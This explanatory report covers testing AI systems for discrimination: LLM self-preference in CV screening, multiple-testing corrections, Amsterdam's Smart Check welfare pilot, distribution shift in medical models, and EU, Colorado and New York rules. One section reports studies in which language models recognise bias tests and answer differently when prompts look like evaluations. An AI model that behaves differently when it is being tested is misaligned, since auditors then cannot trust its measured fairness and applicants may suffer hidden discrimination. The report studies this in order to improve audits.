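The sixth step is useful for studying hidden reasoning but unsuitable for preventing discrimination. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds, so the program discarded 87% of the model's cues in the university test and reported no biases. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the biases still exist. An employer that uses this method should keep every cue that changes decisions, whether or not the model mentions it.

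### A preference for text written by the same model

Some preferences have no obvious connection to a protected characteristic, so few people would think to test for them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 CVs that people wrote before language models were common. They had several models rewrite only the summary at the top of each CV, then had each model choose between its own summary and the human one.

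The larger models strongly preferred their own text to human writing. Bias here is the difference between the probabilities of choosing each text when their quality is equal, and it was between 67% and 82% across the main models. A bias of 82% means that the model chooses its own text 91% of the time and the human's 9%. To separate this bias from a preference for better writing, the researchers controlled for features such as length, vocabulary and tone, and asked 18 people to judge samples without knowing who had written them.

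In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their summaries with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%. The models date from 2024, so an employer would have to measure the effect in the model it uses now. The bias could become indirect discrimination if, for example, older applicants used chatbots less often.

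The order of applications can matter too. Vohra and Ravikiran found that candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in a ranking of four. The effect is small, but an employer that lists applicants alphabetically would give the advantage to the same surnames every time, and surnames are linked to ethnicity. Shuffling the list prevents this.

### Two hundred cues and ten false alarms

Testing many cues produces false alarms, just as testing many combinations of groups does. If 200 cues are each tested at the 5% level, about ten will appear to matter even if none does.

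The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each cue has to pass at 0.025%. This keeps the risk of even one false alarm at or below 5%. Arcuschin and colleagues used this correction.

Correcting for the number of tests also makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose five of the 200 cues each change the acceptance rate by 3 percentage points and the other 195 do nothing. The developer tests each cue on 1,600 pairs, and the model's two decisions differ in a fifth of the pairs. Each real effect then has a 77% chance of being detected at the 5% level, but only a 16% chance after the correction.

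Retesting on fresh data is a better compromise. The developer can use the 5% significance level to pick out about 14 suspicious cues, then retest only those on 3,000 new pairs at a significance level of 5% divided by 14. The table shows the average results.

| Method | Real cues found, out of 5 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% level, no correction | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| Bonferroni correction | 0.8 | 0.05 |
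| 5% level, then a retest on new pairs | 3.0 | 0.03 |

The retest adds only 42,000 pairs to the original 320,000. With the Bonferroni correction alone, the developer would need about 900,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of finding each real cue. The new pairs must come from applications not used in the first round, because further rewrites of the same applications could reproduce the same chance result.

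Another approach allows a few false alarms but limits their share of the reported cues. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the results from the least to the most likely to be due to chance. With 200 cues, it compares the first result with 0.025%, the second with 0.05%, and so on up to 5%. It then reports the last cue whose result is below its limit, along with every cue ranked before it. Törnberg applied this to 2,964 comparisons of names. The procedure suits a first search, when a false alarm leads only to a further test.

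Measuring the size of an effect also requires fresh data. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effects of 3 to 5 points as lower bounds. But estimates that pass a strict threshold tend to be inflated by chance, so some of the true effects may be smaller.

### Cues that nobody proposes and models that change

An automated search tests only the cues its generator proposes. A model that reads 30 random applications has a 26% chance of coming across a detail that appears in 1% of applications. Reading more applications helps, and so does adding suggestions from people who know the field, which Arcuschin and colleagues' program allows. Neither is likely to reveal a signal that nobody can put into words, like the distribution of grey tones in an X-ray.

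A result can also become outdated when the model changes. In Gao and colleagues' name test, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.1 points. Its 2024 successor, GPT-4o-mini, favoured Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, had no significant gap. Among Meta's models, the small Llama 3.1 favoured Black names by 3.0 points, and the larger Llama 3.3 had no significant gap. An employer can't assume that a new version has the same biases as the old one, or even favours the same group.

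A provider may replace a model without notice, so an employer should choose a fixed version if one is available. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) could get dated versions for only some models. When no fixed version is available, an employer can keep its test pairs and rerun them regularly.

### Models that recognise a bias test

A test is misleading if the model behaves differently because it detects the test. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) notes the same problem with human employers, who appear to discriminate less when they detect an experiment. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models can often detect evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between tests and ordinary use in all six models it examined. This doesn't prove that the distinction affects their decisions,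 and *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research that found only a limited effect when models openly mentioned being tested.

Lukk had 14 models divide $10,000 among people asking for financial help. In the obvious version, the requests were identical except for the names. The typical model split the money equally every time, and the average gap between White and other applicants was $36. In the disguised version, each person described a different situation, and Lukk balanced the names and situations across many requests. The typical model split the money equally only 2% of the time, and the average gap rose to $121.

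The models may have recognised the obvious test, but Lukk also offers less suspicious explanations. The models may have learned how to answer prompts that resemble published bias tests, or simply treated identical requests equally. The measure also calls for caution because it ignores which group benefits. Random variation therefore enlarges it, and payments vary more when people's situations differ.

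Vohra and Ravikiran tried to separate these explanations by asking models what a request was for, without suggesting answers. The models described 89% of the obvious tests as checks for bias or fairness, but only 2% of the disguised ones. They ranked all the candidates equally in every obvious test, but also when candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and they usually took those comparisons for bias tests too. The equal rankings could therefore result from recognising a test or from having nothing relevant to compare. The disguised tests also showed no significant ethnic gap.

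Two other studies changed the wording of prompts directly. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025), six open models used "he" less often and "they" more often when prompts drew attention to gender or looked like test questions. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values influence their answers, not discrimination against groups. It found that telling models a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured bias. Together, these results show that models can recognise obvious bias tests and that test-like wording can change their answers, but they don't show that this recognition hides discrimination in hiring or lending.

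Disguising a test takes little effort, so an employer can do it without waiting for this to be settled. It can send the two versions of an application in separate requests, with the instructions it uses for real applicants, and mix them with ordinary applications. It can then show the model the requests in a new session and ask what they were probably for, without suggesting an answer.

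## Trying the system on real cases before full release

A model can pass every test on past records and still treat next month's applicants unfairly. Those applicants may differ from earlier ones, and staff may judge a flagged case differently from the people who labelled the test data. An organisation can look for these problems by trying the system on a limited number of real cases.

### Silent trials and live pilots

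In a silent trial, the model scores real applications, but staff still make their decisions without using the scores. The organisation later compares the scores with what it learns about the applicants. In a live pilot, the scores influence decisions, such as whom an investigator visits.

A silent trial can't show how staff respond to a flag. They may trust it too much or ignore it, and either habit could affect some groups more than others. Only a live pilot can reveal this, but it exposes the people in it to any harm these habits cause.

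A live pilot can prevent discrimination against people outside it, because the organisation can stop a bad system before full release. But the system's scores already affect applicants in the pilot, and a wrongful investigation is just as intrusive during a test. An organisation should therefore answer as many questions as it can by running the system silently, without acting on its output, and save the live pilot for the rest. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, suggest observing a medical model silently at the new site, retraining it if necessary, and only then letting it influence care.

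### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam followed this order with its welfare model, Smart Check. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It expected to save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

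The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that lets staff see how much each feature adds to a score. Its 15 features included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out protected characteristics and postcodes. It dropped age and some other variables after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and advocates. The council still wanted the project stopped, and in March 2022 it argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify the intrusion.

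The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, more than half of them labelled "investigation worthy". To judge fairness, the city compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged (the false positive share).

For its silent trial, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports found that the model wrongly flagged 17.68% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% of Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they, unlike the model, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

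The developers then reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality. This removed most of the gap by nationality but not the gap between men and women. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, but the city missed this because it had not compared parents with non-parents.

Before the live pilot, the city wrote in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on "almost all sensitive characteristics", such as age, country of birth and nationality. The claim was still there when the city last edited the entry in September 2025, almost two years after abandoning the model.

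Lighthouse Reports says the live pilot ran from June to August 2023, but the city says it began in April. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and its bias reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people for investigation than before, and hardly improved the chance that an investigation would find something.

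In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

The city's evaluation was more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a website for research about the city, Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produce fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts also disagree about whether the pilot allowed a comparison with caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced their screening, whereas the Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications. According to the register entry, an enforcement employee checks each application the model flags, which may explain the disagreement. That check would catch some of the model's mistakes but would not show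 whom caseworkers would have flagged on their own.

### Why the bias may have reversed

The 22% figure could be due to chance. How strong it is as evidence depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. Suppose 800 of the applicants were men and 800 were women. The table shows how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in either direction, and how many people a pilot would need for an 80% chance of detecting it.

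| Men wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | Probability of such a gap by chance | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.2% | 16% | 3,200 |
| 20% | 24.4% | 3% | 1,400 |
| 30% | 36.6% | 0.5% | 800 |

The gap between men and women could easily be due to chance if the model wrongly flagged about a tenth of applicants, but chance is an unlikely explanation if it wrongly flagged a third. The analysis also divided applicants into groups in eight different ways, and eight independent comparisons carry a 34% risk of at least one false alarm.

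The gap in the silent trial may also have been partly due to chance. The smallest whole numbers that match all the published percentages for non-Dutch applicants are 61 wrongly flagged people out of 345. If those were the actual counts, the margin of error would run from about 14% to 22%, with the Dutch figure of 13.70% at its lower edge. A developer who corrects a gap that is partly random can overcorrect on new applicants. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 records each from a credit dataset, trained a model on each sample, and found that the measured fairness varied widely.

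The applicants may also have changed between the silent trial and the pilot. The false positive share depends on how many people in a group are faultless:

false positive share = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

The published false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants was 43.88%, and 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged. Dividing the second figure by the first shows that 40% of non-Dutch applicants were faultless, so 60% were worth investigating. The same calculation gives 47% for Dutch applicants. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the test cases were probably not an ordinary mix of applications.

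Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that each group's true and false positive rates stay the same when base rates change, as long as people with the same outcome in the same group still have similar features. They also prove that selection rates and false discovery rates can change. The false positive share changes too, because it depends on the base rate.

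This makes it possible to check whether new base rates could have reversed the bias. After reweighting, the false positive shares of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were about equal. If the base rates in that test were 47% and 60%, the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants was still about 1.3 times the Dutch one (0.53/0.40). Had those false positive rates held in the pilot, where base rates were lower and more similar, the model would have wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants, but it wrongly flagged more Dutch ones. With a Dutch base rate of 10%, the non-Dutch rate would have had to be above 31% to reverse the gap. New base rates alone are therefore a poor explanation, although applicants' features may have changed too.

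The threshold of 0.56 explains much of the surge in investigations. The model had learned from a file in which about half the cases were worth investigating, and a score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. If only 7% of ordinary applications are worth investigating, the starting odds are 7 to 93, or 0.075, instead of 1. The odds at the threshold are then:

1.27 × 0.075 ≈ 0.096

That is a probability of about 9%, so ten out of eleven applicants who scored right at the threshold would have been faultless. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and the city could easily have raised it. But a threshold that applies to everyone does not by itself explain why the bias changed direction. The city could have checked whether the threshold contributed to the change by recalculating the gaps from the pilot's scores at several higher thresholds.

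The last explanation is that the labels may have been biased. An application counted as wrongly flagged when staff decided that it had not deserved investigation, and the city admitted that such judgments were subjective. The pilot wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the same pattern the city had found among its caseworkers. Investigators could have produced both results by clearing these applicants more readily than others with similar files, because each clearance counted as a wrongful flag. This would not explain why the silent trial showed the opposite pattern, unless the experts who reinvestigated those cases were stricter or more consistent. The city could have tested this explanation by asking staff to judge a sample of the pilot files again with names, sex and nationality removed.

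Chance and inconsistent labels seem the most likely explanations for the reversal, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this. Data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead sent their code to officials, who ran it and returned totals. The journalists saw no sign that the numbers had been altered, but they had to trust the city. Officials also could not recreate their original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from the city's own bias report by more than rounding could explain.

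The totals covered one characteristic at a time, so they do not show how the model treated, for example, women with a migration background. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality would not guarantee fairness for such combined groups.

### Why fairness in one place may not carry over to another

Amsterdam used its model in the city where it had tested it, about a year after the applications in its silent trial. Many organisations buy a model that its provider tested somewhere else. This creates distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to test the model and those it is later used on. The cases can differ in who the people are, how common the outcome is in each group, or how the features are recorded. Medical researchers have studied the effect of distribution shift on fairness most closely, because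 hospitals record outcomes and often share their data.

Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognise skin conditions on 12,024 cases from clinics in two US states. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three suggestions. On US test cases, the largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points, so a hospital could reasonably have considered the model fair. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the difference was 12.86 points.

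They then tested which parts of the data had changed and found that all of them had. The Colombian patients were older, and some conditions were more or less common even among people of the same age and sex. The images also differed: for one condition in older women, for example, a typical Colombian case had five photos and a typical US case had three. No single adjustment could have corrected for all these differences.

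A second experiment showed that correcting a model in one setting can make it worse in another. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on general intensive care patients to predict who would stay longer than three days, then applied it to heart patients at the same hospital. The accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings. After a correction meant to equalise error rates by age, the gap fell to 0.8 points among the general patients but rose to 11.4 among the heart patients.

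Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied the same question on a larger scale. They trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on images from a Boston hospital, then tested them on images from other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but this did not hold for fairness. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In another 3, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly associated with smaller gaps elsewhere.

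A small gap can also widen because results worsen faster for one group. One model trained at Stanford declared ill men and ill women healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 points for men.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a model without data from the new site. On average, gaps at new sites were smaller when they picked the model whose internal representation of an image contained the least information about the patient's group than when they picked the model with the smallest gap at the original site. This is useful when a developer can't test at the new site, but the pattern is an average across many models and doesn't guarantee a small gap for any particular one.

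These models are old, but recent studies suggest that the problem persists and developers seldom check for it. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that identify standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested a model at a centre that supplied no training data, and accuracy there fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Eleven compared patient groups, and five of these found significant accuracy gaps of more than 5 points by body mass index, ethnicity or stage of pregnancy. None had set a limit for such gaps in advance.

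Retraining a model on local data may not remove its disparities. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (2025) applied an existing model for predicting prolonged opioid use to patients of the US veterans' health service. Retraining raised the model's AUC, but disparities remained for Hispanic patients, people who had taken opioids before and people with several serious illnesses. A hospital or welfare office that buys a model therefore has to measure disparities on its own cases, even if the provider has tested the model well.

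### Designing a trial that can give an answer

A trial needs a comparison with the process the model would replace. In a silent trial, the model and the caseworkers can screen the same applications without seeing each other's choices. In a live pilot, the office can assign applications at random to the model or to caseworkers, so that both handle the same mix of people in the same months. The investigators who decide whether a flag was justified should not know whether it came from the model or a caseworker. Without such a comparison, Amsterdam could not tell whether the applicants, the model or its own staff had changed. The city also went back to screening by caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected.

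The office also has to follow up people whom nobody flagged. Suppose a model flags 300 of 3,000 applications, and investigators find a problem in 120 of them. The other 180 are false positives. To learn about the remaining 2,700, the office investigates 300 at random and finds problems in 15, or 5%. This suggests that the model missed about 135 problems (5% of 2,700) and that 2,565 unflagged applicants were faultless. The false positive rate is then:

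180 / (180 + 2,565) ≈ 6.6%

The small random sample is enough for this figure, which stays between 6% and 7% across the sample's margin of error. The share of problems the model catches is much less certain. The best estimate is 120 of 255, or 47%, but the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 64%. To compare that share between groups, the office needs a larger sample from each. In a live pilot, these random checks also mean investigating people nobody suspects, so it is better to do most of them in the silent trial, by reviewing files without home visits.

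The trial also has to be large enough to detect the gaps that matter. If the model wrongly flagged a tenth of men, Amsterdam's pilot would have needed about four times as many applications. An office that receives too few applications can run the silent trial longer or pool its results with those of other cities that use the same model.

The office should decide before the trial what results would end it, so that people settle any disagreement about stopping before they know which side the results will support. Paul de Koning, who managed Amsterdam's pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and improve the model, while Groot Wassink thought it would be hard to justify continuing if the algorithm turned out to be heavily biased.

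The rule has to include the largest gap the office will tolerate. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, but no trial could have established that, because every result has a margin of error. An office could decide to release the model only if the whole margin lies within its limit, and to stop the trial early if the gap clearly exceeds it.

Checking the results repeatedly increases the risk of a false alarm. If the office checks five times during the pilot and uses the 5% significance level each time, the chance of stopping a fair model rises to about 14%. Using a 1.6% level for each check brings that chance back to 5%. An office may still prefer the 5% level, because stopping a fair model wastes time and money, whereas continuing with a biased one exposes more people to wrongful investigations.

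A trial also captures only one period. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited five years of records from Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff use purchased software to search for candidates and draw up shortlists. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so the result of a three-month trial would have depended on the year. Over the whole period, men and women had practically equal results, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women's shortlisting rate was 79% of men's, just below the four-fifths limit.

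The same audit shows what an office should record from the start. The agency did not record which candidates the software left out of the search results or systematically find out whom employers hired. Staff did not document the search terms they chose, and 24% of the records did not state the candidate's gender. Galdón-Clavell could therefore measure gaps in the shortlists but often could not tell whether the software, the staff or the data had caused them. The records included no one aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force, and comparing shortlisting rates cannot reveal a group that is missing entirely.

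An employer can run a silent trial of a language model in the same way. Recruiters decide as usual while the model rates the same applications in the background, and the employer stores each rating with the exact instructions and model version that produced it. The employer should also interview some applicants whom the model rated poorly, or it will never learn whether the model was wrong about them. If the provider replaces the model during the trial, the employer must analyse the two versions separately, and the new one needs enough cases of its own before its ratings affect anyone.

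## What the law requires before deployment, and how that has worked

Amsterdam tested its welfare model largely on its own initiative. Several governments have tried to make such checks compulsory. The European Union passed the most detailed law, then postponed its main requirements. Colorado repealed its own law before it took effect. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023, but few employers seem to publish them.

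### The duties in the EU AI Act

The heaviest duties in the EU AI Act of 2024 apply to systems it classes as high-risk, and most of them fall on the provider. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, welfare benefits and policing. Annex I covers products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, act to reduce them, and test the system before release against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance.

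Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the deployer will use the system on, and must reflect the place where it will operate. The provider must also consider its assumptions about what the data measure. Under these rules, Rotterdam would have struggled to show that 52 people under 27 were a representative sample, and the developer of the hospital model would have had to justify using spending as a measure of illness.

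Some deployers must themselves carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most Annex III systems, under Article 27 of the act (law firm Mishcon de Reya's online edition). This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. They have to describe how they will use the system, whom it will affect, how it could harm those people, and what they will do if it does.

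An ordinary private employer is not on that list, so Article 27 does not require a company to assess the effect on people's rights before it uses software to screen job applicants, even though the act classes such software as high-risk. The assessment is also mainly a written exercise, and a welfare office could complete it without running the model on any past cases. The Commission has asked for comments on a draft questionnaire for the assessment (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Adding a question about the results of local testing would make the assessment much more useful.

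### Who checks the provider

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to establish that it meets the EU AI Act's requirements. Under *Article 43*, providers do this themselves for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including jobs, education, credit and welfare. For the eighth area, biometrics (such as face recognition), the provider must bring in an outside body unless it has fully applied the official technical standards.

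A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But if a system continues to learn in use, changes the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial. A hiring model that retrains itself every month might therefore never need a second assessment, even though the experiments with BERT showed that two models trained by the same procedure can rely on gender to very different degrees.

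One practical reason for letting providers assess themselves is that few outside bodies are qualified to do it. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but must consider whether enough assessors exist. Until it does, the main external check is a request from an authority to see the provider's documents.

Beatrice Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, adds that a provider can declare that its system is not high-risk. A model that scores job or benefit applicants would have trouble using this loophole, because the act treats every Annex III system that profiles individuals as high-risk.

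### A postponement to December 2027

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. According to the regulation's preamble, member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities and the technical standards were late. Without those standards, companies would not have known what counted as compliance.

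The delay will have effects after it ends, because systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider that releases a hiring model in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to new customers without meeting the requirements. This gives the provider a reason to rush the release and then put off improvements. But the original act set a deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, even if their design had not changed.

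Article 4a, which permits the use of data on ethnicity and other sensitive traits for bias testing, does not depend on the new date, so providers can start testing now, well before anyone can require them to.

### What the draft bias standard asks for

Article 10 does not state which groups a provider must compare, which measure it must use or how large a gap between groups it may leave. The Commission asked the European standards organisations to supply such detail, as CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* explains. Companies do not have to follow the resulting standards, but most of them probably will, because authorities presume that a company following a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal complies with the duties that standard covers.

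The first of these standards, on quality management, was published in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. The one on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards body DIN, dates the German edition to November 2026. It lists the scope as the assessment and treatment of bias, both in data and in design choices such as the type of algorithm, including bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Under this wording, what counts as bias depends partly on the organisation's own aims, which is odd in a standard meant to support a law against discrimination.

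Napolitano describes what the draft requires of a provider:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. That list is longer than the one in the anti-discrimination directives and includes language, social origin and property.
2. Choose a measure for each risk and justify the choice.
3. Set the tolerances before testing.
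4. Test the data and the system's output. The draft recommends testing real-world outcomes as well but does not require it.
5. Record all of this in a "bias profile" that forms part of the system's technical documentation.

The provider has to show that the system is acceptable, rather than assume it is until a test proves otherwise. The earlier test on 200 men and 200 women should therefore count as failing to show that the system is fair, even though the difference it found was not statistically significant.

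Making outcome tests optional is harder to defend. A welfare model outputs a flag, but the outcome, such as a home visit or a reduced benefit, also depends on staff. An organisation could apparently comply with the draft without running the kind of live pilot that ended Amsterdam's project.

The provider has a great deal of freedom in choosing which measure to use. In an example from Napolitano, 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job. A screening tool finds 80% of the qualified people in each group, so it shows no gap on that measure. But it recommends 40 people from one group and 16 from the other, so the second group's selection rate is only 40% of the first's, far below the four-fifths limit.

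Similarly, the draft standard on risk management leaves providers to set their own risk criteria and specifies no acceptable levels, according to *BS EN 18228 AI Risk Management*, a page from the British standards body BSI.

Some freedom in choosing measures and limits is unavoidable, because no single choice would suit hiring, X-rays and welfare fraud alike. The more serious objection is that standards bodies are settling a political question. According to *Standardised bias?*, an article on their role, these bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to decide such matters alone, and interests that differ this much may be unable to reach a consensus. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness in developing the standards, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*.

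Napolitano also objects that only providers and authorities will see the bias profile, so a rejected applicant will not learn which measure the provider chose or what gap it considered acceptable. Publishing those two facts would reveal little about how a model works and let outsiders judge whether the choice was reasonable.

### Colorado's repealed duty of care

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2024. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. Most deployers would have had to complete an impact assessment every year and after each substantial modification, stating whether the system risked discriminating and what they had done about it. Courts would have presumed that a company that followed these steps had used reasonable care,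 unless the state proved otherwise.

Supporters of the law argued that people turned down by a model can't detect discrimination themselves, so companies should have to look for it. Governor Jared Polis signed it but objected that it regulated the results of AI systems regardless of intent, and he feared that a complicated set of state rules would drive away developers. President Trump singled out Colorado's law in his December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, arguing that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results to avoid differences between groups.

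The order has a point that insisting on equal rates could lead a company to distort accurate predictions of a real difference between groups. That objection is weaker against the Colorado law as written, which required reasonable care, not equal results. Where the recorded outcomes are biased, as with the hospital model, reducing a disparity can make predictions more accurate.

The legislature first postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it. The replacement, SB 26-189, took less than two weeks from its introduction on 1 May to the governor's signature on 14 May, and only one senator and six representatives voted against it at the final readings. *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly's summary, sets out the duties, which begin on 1 January 2027:

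- Developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what categories of data they trained it on, what its known limitations are and how people should review its results.
- Deployers must tell people when they are dealing with such a system.
- After an unfavourable decision, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language.
- The person can ask for the data the system used, have factual errors corrected, and request a human review.

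The 2024 law also provided for notice, correction and human review. The new law keeps those individual rights but drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, and none of the duties in the summary requires anyone to test a system for discrimination. Individual rights are a poor substitute for such a test, because every fact in an applicant's file can be correct while the model still gives too much weight to one of them. A person who reviews one refusal at a time also won't notice if the model refuses women more often than men.

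Only the attorney general can enforce the act itself, and until 2030 must first give a company 60 days to fix any correctable violation. People can still sue over discrimination under older laws, and the new act determines how courts divide the blame between developer and deployer. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027, when the act's duties begin, to adopt rules on what deployers must disclose after an unfavourable decision.

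### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to have had an independent auditor check the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. Since July 2023, the city has been able to fine employers that use these tools without such an audit, and the law has been in force long enough for others to study whether employers obey it.

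For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each ethnic category and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest to get a figure known in the law as an impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the sample's median instead of the selection rate.

The median can hide a gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose 400 women and 600 men apply, and the employer interviews the 100 applicants with the highest scores.

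| | Women | Men | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 600 | |
| Above the median | 170 (42.5%) | 330 (55%) | 0.77 |
| Interviewed | 20 (5%) | 80 (13.3%) | 0.38 |

The audit would report 0.77, just under four-fifths, although the employer interviews women at little more than a third of the men's rate. An auditor could avoid this discrepancy by using the employer's real cutoff.

The law covers neither age nor disability, so an audit would not have helped with two of the three grounds on which Derek Mobley sued Workday. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool scores 0.38 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although other laws might make the tool illegal.

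Few employers seem to publish anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider can't distinguish an employer that is exempt from one that is ignoring the rules, which is a serious flaw in a law that relies on publicity. An employer with a bad audit result also has a reason to decide that it is exempt, because rejected applicants could use the published figures in a lawsuit.

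Lara Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and reached a similar conclusion. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so vendors, employers and auditors used their own definitions. Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right office. Few applicants know that a tool has ranked them, let alone that it needed an audit, so better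 call handling would not have produced many complaints.

### California and the federal government

California takes a lighter approach. Since October 2025, its civil rights rules have stated that the state's ban on employment discrimination covers automated systems. The rules do not require a bias test, but a court may consider whether an employer ran one, how good and how recent it was, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must also keep the relevant records for four years. From January 2027, separate privacy rules will require businesses to notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions about them.

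The federal government has moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to avoid using disparate impact liability as far as the law allows, arguing that it pushes employers to consider race so that their numbers look balanced. The EEOC then decided to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

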